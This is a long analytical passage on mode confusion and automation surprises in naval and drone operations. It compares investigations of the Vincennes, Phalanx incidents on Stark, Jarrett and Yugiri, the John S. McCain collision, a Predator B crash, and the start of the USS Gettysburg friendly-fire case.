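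Dotterway tried to test whether the crew had seen data from two aircraft. She compared the tapes with 18 altitudes that operators remembered. Most of the altitudes up to about 10:22 were close to the airliner's real altitude, but many of the later ones were thousands of feet too low. She concluded that operators had been looking at the A-6.

Together, the 18 memories showed only a loose downward trend, with a correlation of −0.49 between altitude and time. Dotterway then removed seven that were close to the tapes and two that seemed out of place. The remaining nine gave a correlation of −0.84, or −0.90 with the A-6's recorded altitude added. The stronger correlation is partly circular, because removing memories that were mostly consistent with a climbing aircraft made the rest look more like a descending one.

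Her evidence about speed is better. Two operators remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots. The A-6 was flying at 448, while the airliner never exceeded 385 before the missiles hit it.

The timing is a serious problem for the strong version of her theory, in which eight operators saw the A-6's data. Most of the low altitudes they remembered date from the launch or the minute before it. But the inquiry's timeline records only one console selecting track number 4474 while it referred to the A-6, and that selection lasted five seconds. The system had dropped the track before Rogers turned the key.

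The reassigned track number could still explain the rumor of a descent if one operator looked up 4474 and reported what the console displayed, and others remembered what they heard. But the inquiry found that the altitudes passed to Rogers were still correct at 20 miles. It also placed the descent that one operator remembered at 10:21, a minute before the lookup, though many of its times are estimates.

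Fogarty's report rejects a "track crossover", in which two aircraft share a number, but only for 4131. That does not show that the reuse of 4474 was harmless, and the report's own timeline includes that reuse. Rogers says the investigators heard about the problem. Roberts, Dotterway's thesis advisor, found no sign that they had fully taken it into account and doubts that anyone will ever settle the question. *The Vicennes incident*, a later article that uses the inquiry's unclassified data, presents the mix-up as one possible explanation, which is about as much as the evidence supports. The number came to refer to a different aircraft, and somebody looked it up at a critical moment, but nobody has shown that the result reached Rogers or affected his decision.

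### Was it mode confusion?

The crew was not confused about the engagement mode. Nobody thought Aegis was about to fire on its own or that a launch would be only a drill, so telling Rogers the mode a minute earlier would have changed nothing. The tapes show how much human action the launch required. One operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar for the missiles more than 20 times, but the system rejected the requests because the anti-air warfare coordinator had not completed the authorization. The coordinator had been pressing the wrong buttons and found the right one three seconds after Rogers turned the key.

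The IFF error comes closer to mode confusion. The range gate setting determined which replies the supervisor saw, and he interpreted them as if the gate had followed the airliner. If the inquiry's reconstruction is right, he misunderstood how his equipment behaved in its current setting, which is mode confusion in a small but important part of the system.

The change in the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 resembles an indirect mode change, although a track number identifies an object and does not govern how the system behaves. Typing 4474 brought up the airliner at 10:17 and a Navy jet at 10:22. No one on Vincennes had asked for the change, and no alert announced it. Pilots faced a similar problem when their autopilot left Vertical Speed mode by itself.

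If someone had told Rogers at 10:23 that track number 4474 now belonged to an American jet and that the F-14's reply had probably come from the airfield, he would have had fewer reasons to fire. He would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that had taken off from a military airfield and ignored repeated warnings, and that was flying toward his ship during a battle. Crowe thought those facts were enough to justify firing. But Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles because one piece of evidence was missing, so he might have waited longer.

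## Choosing the mode of a ship's last-defense gun

Phalanx is an automated gun that warships use against missiles that have got past their other defenses. The engagement mode, which nobody on Vincennes was wrong about, is a Phalanx crew's most important choice because an incoming missile is within the gun's range for only about ten seconds. The gun may fire on friendly forces if it is in automatic mode, and may fire too late or not at all if it is in manual or standby.

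The gun was in a different mode in each of three well-known incidents: standby on USS Stark in 1987, automatic on USS Jarrett in 1991, and manual on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri in 1996. No account suggests that the crews of Jarrett or Yugiri were wrong about the mode, but Stark's captain may have been.

### How Phalanx selects and fires

Phalanx puts a six-barreled 20 mm gun, two radars and a computer on one mount. Robert Stoner's history of the gun on NavWeaps, a naval weapons reference site, describes the firing sequence. The search radar picks up an object at about 10 nautical miles, and the computer starts tracking it. The computer discards objects that are moving away from the ship, could not maneuver to hit it, or are outside a speed range that the operator can adjust. At about 5 miles the second radar locks on to the most urgent threat, and at about 2 miles the gun opens fire. Early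 versions fired 3,000 rounds a minute.

The second radar follows both the target and the stream of bullets, and the computer corrects the aim until they meet. The gun stops firing when the target disappears from the radar or abruptly changes speed and direction as it breaks up.

Phalanx does not use identification friend or foe (IFF), so a friendly jet flying low and fast toward the ship can meet all of these criteria.

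| Setting | What the gun does | What the operator must do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | Does not engage | Select another mode before any engagement | The missile arrives first |
| Manual | Finds a threat and recommends firing | Order the gun to fire | The operator is late or absent, or approves the wrong target |
| Automatic | Finds a threat and fires | Nothing, but can override the gun | The gun fires on a friend or a false target |

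The name "manual" is misleading, because the operator does not have to find the target or aim. The mode is semi-automatic, like Patriot's. The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* lists both a fully manual mode and one that needs approval to fire, so "manual" may not mean the same thing on every version of the gun.

As with Patriot, the best mode depends on whether a missile or a friendly aircraft is more likely to be approaching. A single aircraft turning toward the ship can reverse the odds within a minute. A crew that normally uses manual therefore needs someone at the console ready to fire or change the mode, since an unattended gun protects the ship no better in manual than in standby.

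### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of May 17, 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate Stark, which was patrolling the central Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. Iraq was at war with Iran, and the pilot had apparently mistaken Stark for an Iranian ship. The best record is the formal investigation by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with many passages blacked out.

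Sharp found that Phalanx was in standby throughout the attack and that nobody had switched it to manual. But a few days after the attack, the ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, had said that the gun was in manual and that he could not switch it to automatic in time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*.

Sharp's finding is more reliable because his team set out to establish the mode of each system and questioned everyone involved. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, a 1988 magazine article, gives a third version, in which the gun was off until the crew put it in standby about a minute before the first missile hit. Sharp's account and the article both rule out manual and automatic modes.

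Brindel had a good reason to avoid automatic mode. He said the gun might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). According to Time, he later told an interviewer that an American warship had nearly shot down an Iranian 747 full of pilgrims in 1985, and that every U.S. commander in the Gulf had this incident drilled into him. The Iraqi air force had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. A 1987 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times argued that Brindel would have been derelict if he had used automatic mode.

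Industry sources replied that the crew could have programmed the gun to look only for objects moving as fast as a missile. This would have protected slower aircraft. But the Exocets flew about 11 miles a minute, which a fast jet can match, so some risk to fast jets would have remained.

In manual, the gun would not have fired without an order, so the danger to friendly aircraft does not explain why it was in standby instead. Commanders of Patriot units in 2003 deliberately used standby to restrain automatic fire. On Stark, the gun seems to have been in standby because the watch did not expect to fight.

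The gun's operator left the combat information center for the toilet at about 8:50 p.m., 19 minutes before the first missile hit. A senior technician had given him permission, but nobody told the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, who was in charge of the room. The weapons control officer's console was also unattended. At 9:03 a radar operator asked to send the Mirage a standard warning, and Moncrief answered, "No, wait." He and others assumed that the plane would fly past.

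The Mirage turned toward Stark at 9:05, from 32.5 miles away. Moncrief did not notice until about 9:07, around the time the Mirage fired the first missile. He then sent for the captain and ordered radio warnings, and a technician went to arm the launchers for chaff, radar-reflecting material that decoys missiles. The crew never fired a weapon or launched the chaff.

A crew could prepare for an attack without using the gun's automatic mode. Three days earlier, another Mirage had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. When the Mirage was 39 miles away, the crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship broadside so its weapons could aim at the plane, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The Mirage did not turn toward the ship.

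### Did Stark's captain know the mode?

Brindel and his watch also disagreed about how ready the ship was. The weapons control officer, a radar supervisor and Moncrief thought it was in Condition III White, while Brindel thought it was in Condition III Yellow, a higher state of readiness. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the weapons control officer had not set up his console for Yellow because he believed the ship was in White. A captain who thought his ship was in Yellow could easily have assumed that its gun was in manual.

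If Brindel made that assumption, he was confused about the mode. But he also had a personal reason to describe the ship as readier than it was. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that a Navy review later recommended courts-martial for him and Moncrief, but both instead received reprimands and left the Navy.

Even if Brindel was confused about the gun's mode, his confusion explains little about the attack. He was in his cabin, and nobody had told him that Stark's own radar had found the Mirage. Moncrief was the person who needed to act, and Sharp's published findings do not establish which mode he thought the gun was in. A reminder at 9:05 would probably have made no difference, because he still saw no threat. By 9:08 he was trying to get the ship ready, and a reminder might have led him to switch the gun to automatic. The failure to recognize an attack therefore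 explains the outcome better than mode confusion does. Leaving the gun in standby was an error of omission that followed from that failure.

Automatic mode alone might not have saved the ship. The missiles came from about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the edge of the area the Phalanx gun could cover, and the ship never turned to give the gun a clear shot. The U.S. Naval Institute thought Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if the crew had turned the ship and selected automatic mode.

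The gun's condition was also doubtful. It had intermittently failed one of its tests because of a badly connected wire. The crew had not fired it since March 22, and some wrongly believed they could practice firing it only in an approved gunnery area.

### Should the alarm have sounded?

Pentagon officials were puzzled that the first warning of a missile seemed to come from a lookout. Sources told the Los Angeles Times that even in manual mode, the gun's radar should have sounded an alarm early enough for the crew to fire. This is consistent with manual mode, in which the operator depends on the system to find the threat and recommend firing.

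But the officials were relying on Brindel's statement that the gun was in manual. It is much less clear that there should have been an alarm with the gun in standby. The U.S. Naval Institute states that the gun began to search for targets in standby, but the Institute found no indication that it detected the missiles. They may have approached along the edge of the gun's blind zone, in which case it could have missed them in manual too.

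Stark had another alarm, on a receiver that detects the radar signals of aircraft and missiles. Its operator had turned off the audible missile warning because it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals. He knew the sound was off, but he now had to notice a symbol on his screen instead. Neither he nor the other operator saw a missile warning, and it is uncertain whether the receiver ever displayed one.

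### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was escorting the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. Missouri launched chaff against a reported missile, Jarrett's Phalanx gun fired at the chaff, and some of the bullets hit Missouri. Writers often cite the incident as proof that automatic mode is dangerous.

The main official account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of a study of troops' exposure to depleted uranium. It puts Jarrett two to three miles from Missouri, with its gun in automatic mode. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds had struck the ship. Three bounced off, and the fourth went through thin metal and a guest cabin. Nobody was hurt. The distance is close to the bullets' maximum range of about 5.5 kilometers (3.4 miles), which fits the department's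 description of the bullets as mostly spent.

Accounts conflict on when this happened. The Department of Defense places it during an Iraqi attack with a Silkworm anti-ship missile, which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down. *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* (Parken, 2023) describes two alarms. Iraqi forces fired Silkworms before dawn, but Jarrett was too far away to engage them and its gun did not fire. That afternoon, Iraqi troops blew up an oil well, and the crew of another British destroyer saw the smoke and warned the other ships of a missile. Missouri's chaff fell between Missouri and Jarrett, and Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff.

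Parken's version is more convincing on the timing, because it separates events that the Department of Defense covers in a few sentences. If Parken's version is right, there was no missile to shoot at. In both versions, Jarrett's gun was in automatic mode and fired at chaff.

The Department of Defense writes that the gun "malfunctioned" and fired "for some reason", but it does not identify a fault. A malfunction is plausible because drifting chaff should be too slow to meet the gun's criteria. The crew could also have set the speed limits badly, or the software could have misread the radar echoes. Missouri's crew switched its four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic during the morning attack, and they did not fire, so automatic mode alone did not make a gun fire whenever chaff was nearby.

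The crew had apparently chosen automatic mode deliberately, which was reasonable because Iraqi forces had fired real missiles that morning. The incident was an automation surprise, because the gun engaged chaff it was supposed to ignore, but there is no evidence of mode confusion. Telling the crew that the gun was in automatic would not have warned them that it would fire at chaff. With the gun in manual, an operator might have refused to fire, but would have had only seconds to decide whether the target was real.

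### The Japanese destroyer Yugiri, 1996

On June 4, 1996, Yugiri's Phalanx shot down a U.S. Navy A-6 attack jet during an exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The jet was towing a target for the ship to practice on. Both crew members ejected, and a boat from Yugiri rescued them.

The exercise tested how quickly the crew could respond to an air threat, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. The A-6 flew past at 700 feet and 340 knots. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind it, while a Japanese official said the cable was only 100 meters long. The American figure is much more plausible. At that speed, a target 2.5 miles back would pass the ship about 26 seconds after the aircraft, which leaves time to let the aircraft go by before firing, while a target 100 meters back would pass only about half a second after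 it.

Japanese officials at first suspected a mechanical failure. They said the gun was supposed to be programmed so that it could not shoot down the plane, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). Japan's Defense Agency later rejected that explanation and concluded that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to catch the mistake, according to the paper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

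Stoner adds that a review board found the gun was in manual control and the A-6 was still within its range when the officer gave the order. The gun's radar had locked on to the aircraft instead of the target. This would be expected from its selection criteria, because the aircraft arrived first and was flying toward the ship. Once the aircraft had passed, the computer should have discarded it as outbound and moved on to the target.

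Manual was the right mode for this exercise, since a gun in automatic could have fired at the A-6 without any order. But manual mode protected the aircrew only if the officer checked what the gun was aiming at. He needed to know which of the two objects the radar was tracking, and a reminder of the mode, which he already knew, would not have told him. If he believed, as the officials did, that the gun's programming would protect the plane, he was mistaken about how it behaved in manual mode, but there is no mention of such a belief in the Defense Agency's published findings or in Stoner's account.

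A later version of Phalanx, Block 1B, has cameras that let operators identify a target by sight before they fire, according to *Last line of defense*, a page from the gun's manufacturer, RTX. An operator using them could probably have told a jet from a towed target on a clear day like that one, but in automatic mode the gun can fire before anyone has looked at the camera picture.

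## Control passed between stations: USS John S. McCain and a Predator B

A Phalanx operator has to know the mode of one gun, but on many other systems, people at different consoles can control the same equipment, so they also have to know which console is in control. In August 2017, sailors on the destroyer USS John S. McCain lost track of which console was in control near Singapore, and their ship collided with a tanker. Ten sailors died. In April 2006, a pilot in Arizona unknowingly shut off the engine of a Predator B border patrol drone when moving control of it from one console to another.

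Neither accident involved firing a weapon, but both are better documented than most weapon incidents and so show mode confusion more clearly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated both, and the Navy also investigated the collision. The investigators published what the equipment had recorded and what the operators said they had believed.

### The McCain's steering modes

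In 2016 technicians replaced the McCain's traditional steering controls with a touch-screen navigation system. The Navy wanted it partly so that destroyers could sail with fewer people on the bridge, according to an investigation by Miller, Rose and colleagues for the news organization ProPublica.

Sailors on the John S. McCain could steer from several stations. The helm and the lee helm were side by side on the bridge, and a backup station, aft steering, was in the rear of the ship. One sailor at the helm could control both the rudders and the propellers, or control only the rudders while a second sailor at the lee helm controlled the propellers.

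The steering mode determined how control moved from one station to another. In computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to press buttons before control moved. In backup manual mode, the system automatically made control available to every other station, and a sailor at any of them could take it without anyone else's agreement. In an emergency, such as an attack that destroyed the bridge, this let sailors elsewhere take over at once.

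*HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule's digest of the two official investigations, notes that the written guidance treated computer-assisted steering as normal, but the McCain and similar ships often used backup manual mode. The McCain's captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had stopped trusting the automation. The system had issued 63 alerts that month, most of them about steering, and technicians were waiting in Singapore to examine it. After another false alarm at about 4:35 a.m. on August 21, he ordered backup manual mode. "I'm a dinosaur, maybe, but that's why I do it," he told investigators.

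The mode's name probably encouraged him, although "manual" was as misleading here as on Phalanx. It suggested that the people on the bridge would have more control over the steering, but anyone at another station could now take it from them.

### "Loss of steering"

At 5:19 a.m. the McCain was entering one of the world's busiest shipping lanes in the dark and overtaking the tanker Alnic MC at nearly twice its speed. Sanchez saw that his helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, was struggling to steer and adjust speed at the same time. He ordered the crew to move speed control to Dontrius Mitchell at the lee helm. Bordeaux was supposed to keep control of steering.

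According to the log in the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the lee helm took control of steering at 5:20:39 and of the left (port) propeller shaft eight seconds later. Control of the right (starboard) shaft stayed at the helm for more than a minute after that.

| Time | Station with steering | Event | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:19 | Helm | Captain orders speed control moved to the lee helm | The helm will keep the steering |
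| 5:20:39 | Lee helm | Steering moves | Nobody notices |
| 5:21 | Lee helm | Helmsman reports a loss of steering | The steering has failed |
| 5:22:07 | Lee helm | Only the port shaft slows | Both shafts are slowing |
| 5:23:01 | Aft steering | Aft crew takes control, as ordered | Aft steering has control |
| 5:23:16 | Helm | Someone on the bridge presses an override button | The button sends control aft |
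| 5:23:27 | Aft steering | Aft crew takes control again | The bridge has just announced that it can steer |
| 5:23:58 | Aft steering | Collision | |

Nobody knows who transferred the steering. Bordeaux, Mitchell and a third sailor at the console all denied touching any control that could have transferred it, but the system's logs showed no malfunction. According to findings reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker, the NTSB concluded that someone at the lee helm had probably taken control without any action at the helm, which was possible only in backup manual mode.

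The order of events in the log suggests that a sailor who meant to take control of the port shaft may have selected steering by mistake, then selected the shaft. Soule's *HRO 9j Collision at Sea* gives the opposite order, with control of the shaft moving first, which would fit this explanation less well. The Navy's log is the better source because it gives both times to the second.

Bordeaux had good reason to think the steering had failed. He turned the wheel slightly left, then slightly right, and the ship did not respond. He had been holding one to four degrees of right rudder against the current, but the rudders moved to center when control passed to the lee helm, so the ship began drifting left, toward the Alnic. The crew had also seen dozens of steering alerts that month and was ready to believe there was another fault. Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who trusted their system too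 much, this crew distrusted theirs, which made them slower to consider that the steering was working.

Both sailors' screens correctly showed that the lee helm had control, but the indicator was a small box of green text, only slightly larger than 12-point type, according to Miller and colleagues. The crew was looking for a fault, not checking which station had control, and shifted to the spare steering units within about 15 seconds of the report. That made no difference because the original units were working.

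### The throttles

The McCain had two propeller shafts, each with its own throttle on a touch screen. When the throttles were "ganged", or linked, moving one also moved the other; otherwise, each controlled only its own shaft. Reducing the port throttle would therefore slow the ship when the throttles were ganged but turn it when they were not.

The system unganged the throttles automatically when control of the port shaft moved to the lee helm. This was an indirect mode change, like the autopilot's switch from Vertical Speed to Level Change. Anthony Gillilan, the boatswain's mate transferring the shafts, had to stop halfway to announce the loss of steering over the ship's intercom. Mitchell later got control of the starboard shaft too and remembered checking the box to gang the throttles again, but the logs show that the throttles remained separate.

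When Sanchez ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, Mitchell reduced the port shaft from 87 revolutions per minute to 44. The starboard shaft stayed at 87 for more than a minute and pushed the ship further to the left. The McCain had turned about 12 degrees in the minute before the mismatch, and it turned another 33 in the next 80 seconds.

This was a mode error even if Mitchell's memory is accurate, because he acted as if the throttles were linked. It was also an automation surprise for the officers. Sanchez's second in command remembered wondering, "Why are we turning?" Sanchez stared at an indicator that correctly showed the rudders at zero while his ship swung left.

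The touch screen's contribution is harder to judge. The NTSB wrote that it "deprived the lee helmsman of tactile feedback", according to Task & Purpose. A sailor with a hand on two levers can feel that one has moved without the other. But when investigators visited a similar destroyer, they found that the propeller speed displays were visible from almost anywhere on the bridge. The McCain's crew had that information but did not use it because everyone was concentrating on the rudders. Levers might have helped Mitchell notice the mismatch as he caused it, when it would have been easiest to correct.

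### The red button

The helm and aft steering each had a large red button that transferred steering control to that station. The first step in the ship's procedure for a loss of steering was to press the button at the helm. The NTSB concluded that pressing it when the trouble began would have restored control and probably prevented the collision.

The officer of the deck, who was responsible for the ship's safe navigation, told investigators that she skipped that step because the button's official name was "emergency-override-to-manual" and she believed the steering was already in backup manual mode. It had been in that mode until 5:20:39, when, according to the Navy's log, the lee helm took control in computer-assisted mode. The transfer had therefore changed both the station and the mode. If her account is accurate, she made a textbook mode error by skipping the button.

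Bordeaux had a different reason for not pressing the button. He and many others on the ship thought it would send control to aft steering. A prominent mode display might have corrected the officer's mistake, but it would not have shown Bordeaux what the button did.

The misunderstanding caused more trouble two minutes later. The aft crew took control at 5:23:01, as ordered. Someone on the bridge then pressed the helm's red button, trying to send control aft, but this took control away from the aft crew. Bordeaux could now steer, and the bridge announced it. Sanchez ordered a turn to the right, away from the Alnic, but before Bordeaux could carry it out, the aft crew took control again, still following the earlier order.

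The aft helmsman had not checked his own console, where the rudder was set to 33 degrees left, before taking control. Sailors on the bridge saw the rudders swing as far as 15 degrees left before the aft crew corrected them to 15 degrees right. The correction nearly stopped the turn, 14 seconds before the Alnic's bow hit the McCain's port side.

Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* attributes the left rudder to the first time the aft crew took control. Soule, following the NTSB, attributes it to the second time, which better fits what the sailors on the bridge saw. Either way, the aft helmsman took over with a rudder setting he did not know about.

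### Training, discipline and design

The Navy blamed the collision mainly on complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures. Its statement, *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017), also says that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, had been properly trained to work the console during a steering emergency.

The crew did violate some procedures. It did not press the red button or warn nearby ships by radio. Sanchez had also rejected advice to bring in a more experienced team, including a master helmsman, before the ship entered the strait. He wanted to give the crew more rest. The Navy thought the collision would have been unlikely if he had taken that advice.

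But the crew had no adequate procedure for transferring control, where the trouble began, so the charge does not fit that step. The ship's written instructions did not explain how to shift steering from one bridge station to another. The Navy's procedures did not cover ganging the throttles or warn that some actions would ungang them. The technical manual did not explain the word "ganged" on the screen.

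The training was also poor. Bordeaux had joined the Navy six months earlier and had steered the ship alone only six times. Mitchell and Gillilan were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had a different system. Sanchez signed Gillilan's qualification card on the day Gillilan came aboard. The ship's qualification program did not require sailors to show they could transfer control between stations. The chief petty officer in charge of their training had received at most an hour of instruction. He and Sanchez pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

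Fatigue made this worse. The 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24 hours, and the NTSB singled out the lee helmsman as acutely fatigued.

The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* lists the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It lists backup manual mode as a contributing factor. The NTSB's explanation is more convincing than the Navy's emphasis on complacency, because sailors cannot become complacent about a procedure they were never taught.

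Poor training produced the mode confusion, so the two explanations are compatible. If someone had told Bordeaux at 5:21 that the lee helm had the steering, Mitchell could have steered, or the crew could have moved control back. The ships were then almost 600 yards apart, and the McCain had barely begun to turn. Mode confusion therefore explains the turn very well, but it is a weaker explanation for why a crew that thought it could not steer failed to warn anyone. Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision* reports that Singapore's transport ministry also faulted the tanker's crew for doing too little, but the NTSB thought the tanker's master could not have recognized the danger in time.

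In *HRO 9i Collision at Sea*, Soule objects to how the official reports use the word "confusion". The Navy says that the captain's order confused the watch team, but neither report establishes who on the team was confused or why. Soule would rather know how the officers understood the traffic around them than who pressed which button. This is a fair criticism of what the reports say about the order itself. It applies less to their account of the next three minutes, because investigators could compare the logs with what the officer of the deck and the helmsman said they had believed about the steering.

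### Physical throttles

The NTSB found that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely. According to Naval Technology, the NTSB explained that operators can see or feel whether mechanical throttles are ganged (linked to move together). The Navy told ProPublica that it would install physical throttles and simpler touch screens on new destroyers and refit 32 existing ones over seven years.

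Physical throttles address the mismatch between the shafts, but they would not have prevented steering control from shifting to the lee helm. To prevent that, the NTSB separately recommended using computer-assisted steering except in emergencies. Captains will follow this rule more willingly if the automation stops giving false alarms, because those alarms led Sanchez to use the other mode.

The Navy also sent instructions to every destroyer, warning that four control locations on the bridge could lead to "inadvertent transfer of control or loss of awareness of control location". It required captains to use separate sailors for steering and speed whenever they used the system. Sanchez had ordered the same arrangement, but in the middle of traffic. A ship that always assigns the two jobs separately has less need to transfer control at a dangerous moment.

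The Navy's wider review of its collisions criticized designers for adding automation to save money without considering its effect on operators. Ding makes a similar argument about Patriot, tracing operators' trouble back to acquisition. Ding's argument fits the McCain better than Patriot, because the unexplained controls and the one-sided transfers were both part of the system the Navy bought.

### One lever with two jobs

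U.S. Customs and Border Protection flew its Predator B from a ground station at an Army airfield in Arizona. The station had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew the aircraft from the first, and a Border Patrol agent operated its camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could fly from the second.

Each console had the same levers, but their functions depended on the console's current task. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the condition lever controlled the engine's fuel valve on one console and the camera's iris on the other.

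| Lever position | Console flying the aircraft | Console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

The camera operator usually left the lever in the middle. This was harmless as long as that console was operating the camera.

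During a night patrol on April 25, 2006, the pilot's console froze, and he switched control to the second console. The checklist for this problem required him to match the second console's levers to the first's before switching, which meant moving the condition lever forward. He did not consult the checklist or match the levers. When the second console took over, its condition lever was still in the middle position, which cut off fuel to the engine.

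The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing altitude but did not know why. The main display on his original console would have shown engine data in red, but the second console did not usually show these data because camera operators did not need them. Another display listed several highlighted warnings in no order of importance, and the station used the same alarm tone for every fault. From these displays and alarms, the pilot could not tell whether the second console had also frozen.

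He then started the procedure for a lost data link, in which the aircraft flies a preset route by itself until its crew regains contact. Without an engine, it kept descending. It had shut down its satellite link to save battery power, and it soon dropped too low for a direct radio link to the ground station. It crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, but nobody on the ground was hurt. Recorded data showed that the second console had been working normally. If the pilot had recognized the problem quickly, he should have been able to restart the engine.

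The NTSB named the pilot's failure to use the checklist as the probable cause, along with the absence of a flight instructor, whose presence was a condition of his approval to fly the Predator B. It also blamed repeated console freezes that nobody had fixed. The published account does not say whether the pilot had forgotten about the lever or never thought about it, so it is unclear what he believed when he switched consoles. There is better evidence that he did not know, in the minutes that followed, that the lever on his console was cutting off the engine's fuel. If he had been reminded of this before the switch, he would almost certainly have moved the lever.

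Pilot carelessness does not fully explain the Arizona accident. A Coast Guard crew had already made the same mistake in July 2004, when they accidentally cut off the fuel while switching control positions on a very similar aircraft, though they managed to restart the engine. The manufacturer had left a checklist as the main protection against this error.

The NTSB found a related problem with the lost-link procedure. One pilot had entered a lost-link altitude at takeoff, as required, but did not raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that needed a higher one. He did not understand that the aircraft would descend to the old altitude if it lost contact. Airline pilots made a similar mistake when they changed their cruise speed but did not update the stored descent speed.

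### What more operators and consoles add

The McCain's crew ran into the problem with shared control that Sarter and Woods had described. Each station adds a person whose actions the others need to know about, and in a dark room during an emergency they may not see or hear what that person does.

Extra operators can also undo each other's corrections. The aft crew was obeying the captain when it took the steering for the second time, and Bordeaux was about to obey him too. Either action alone would have caused no problem, but the captain had given the helm a new order while his old one was still in force at the other end of the ship.

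Both accidents also show that a transfer of control can act as a command. The equipment immediately responds to the receiving console's settings, even if the operator there has not touched anything. The McCain's rudders moved to center when the lee helm took over and to the left when aft steering did. The Predator's engine stopped because a lever on the receiving console had been set for a camera. Operators tend to think a transfer only changes who gives the next order, so they have no reason to expect the equipment to respond to the transfer itself.

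A change proposed for General Atomics' system after the Arizona crash would block a transfer of control if the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. That would have saved the aircraft if the pilot had then moved the lever. A similar block on a warship would be riskier, because a crew may need to take control from a station that has been destroyed and cannot confirm its settings. The NTSB could not judge the Predator change because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the details.

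Crews have made similar mistakes on other Navy ships, usually without serious harm. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes a ship that left its pier while aft steering still had control from the previous day's checks. The helmsman reported a loss of steering. The sailor in aft steering then worked the switches to take control, but because he already had it, he sent control to the bridge instead. The crew took up to 20 minutes to resolve the problem while tugs held the ship in place.

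On another ship, a helmsman coming on watch assumed the autopilot was on when the ship was in hand steering. The ship drifted about 40 degrees off course, toward a tug and its tow, before the navigator noticed. On a third, a civilian mariner mistook a ringing phone for the steering alarm and took control from the bridge while another ship was alongside for refueling or resupply. The steering machinery was working in all three cases. Navy ships use more than 20 different control consoles, so sailors who change ships may have to relearn how to check who is steering.

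## USS Gettysburg and the 2026 shootdowns

Early on December 22, 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two U.S. Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and data links had been failing for weeks, but the team that decided to fire believed they were working. Like the McCain's sailors, the people on watch were wrong about the state of their own equipment, though this time nobody had selected that state.

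The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, it was the most heavily redacted of four reports on accidents during the same deployment. The unredacted passages give a fairly clear sequence of events but contain less detail about what was on each operator's screen.

### The night of the strike

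Gettysburg belonged to a strike group led by the carrier Harry S. Truman, which entered the Red Sea on December 14 to protect shipping from the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group. The cruiser was in charge of defending the whole group against aircraft and missiles. But according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it three days earlier.

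On the evening of December 21, the group launched its first strike on Houthi targets. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) reconstructs the timeline from the redacted report. The carrier's aviators could not recall anyone from Gettysburg's air defense team at the planning meeting. The cruiser's crew had a couple of printed slides from the meeting, but the slides left out the plan for the defending fighters and the ranges at which fighters and ships would hand targets to each other.

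The Houthis responded sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, a U.S. official said in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Commanders also assigned some of the returning strike jets to air defense, so the original plan no longer reliably showed which aircraft were still flying. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the reassignment "surprised" him, and he called his superiors to voice concern, according to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*.

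By 9:51 p.m. GMT, already December 22 in the Red Sea, the strike aircraft had landed. Some defending fighters, the jets that refueled them and an E-2D Hawkeye radar plane were still in the air, but observers on Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft were back.

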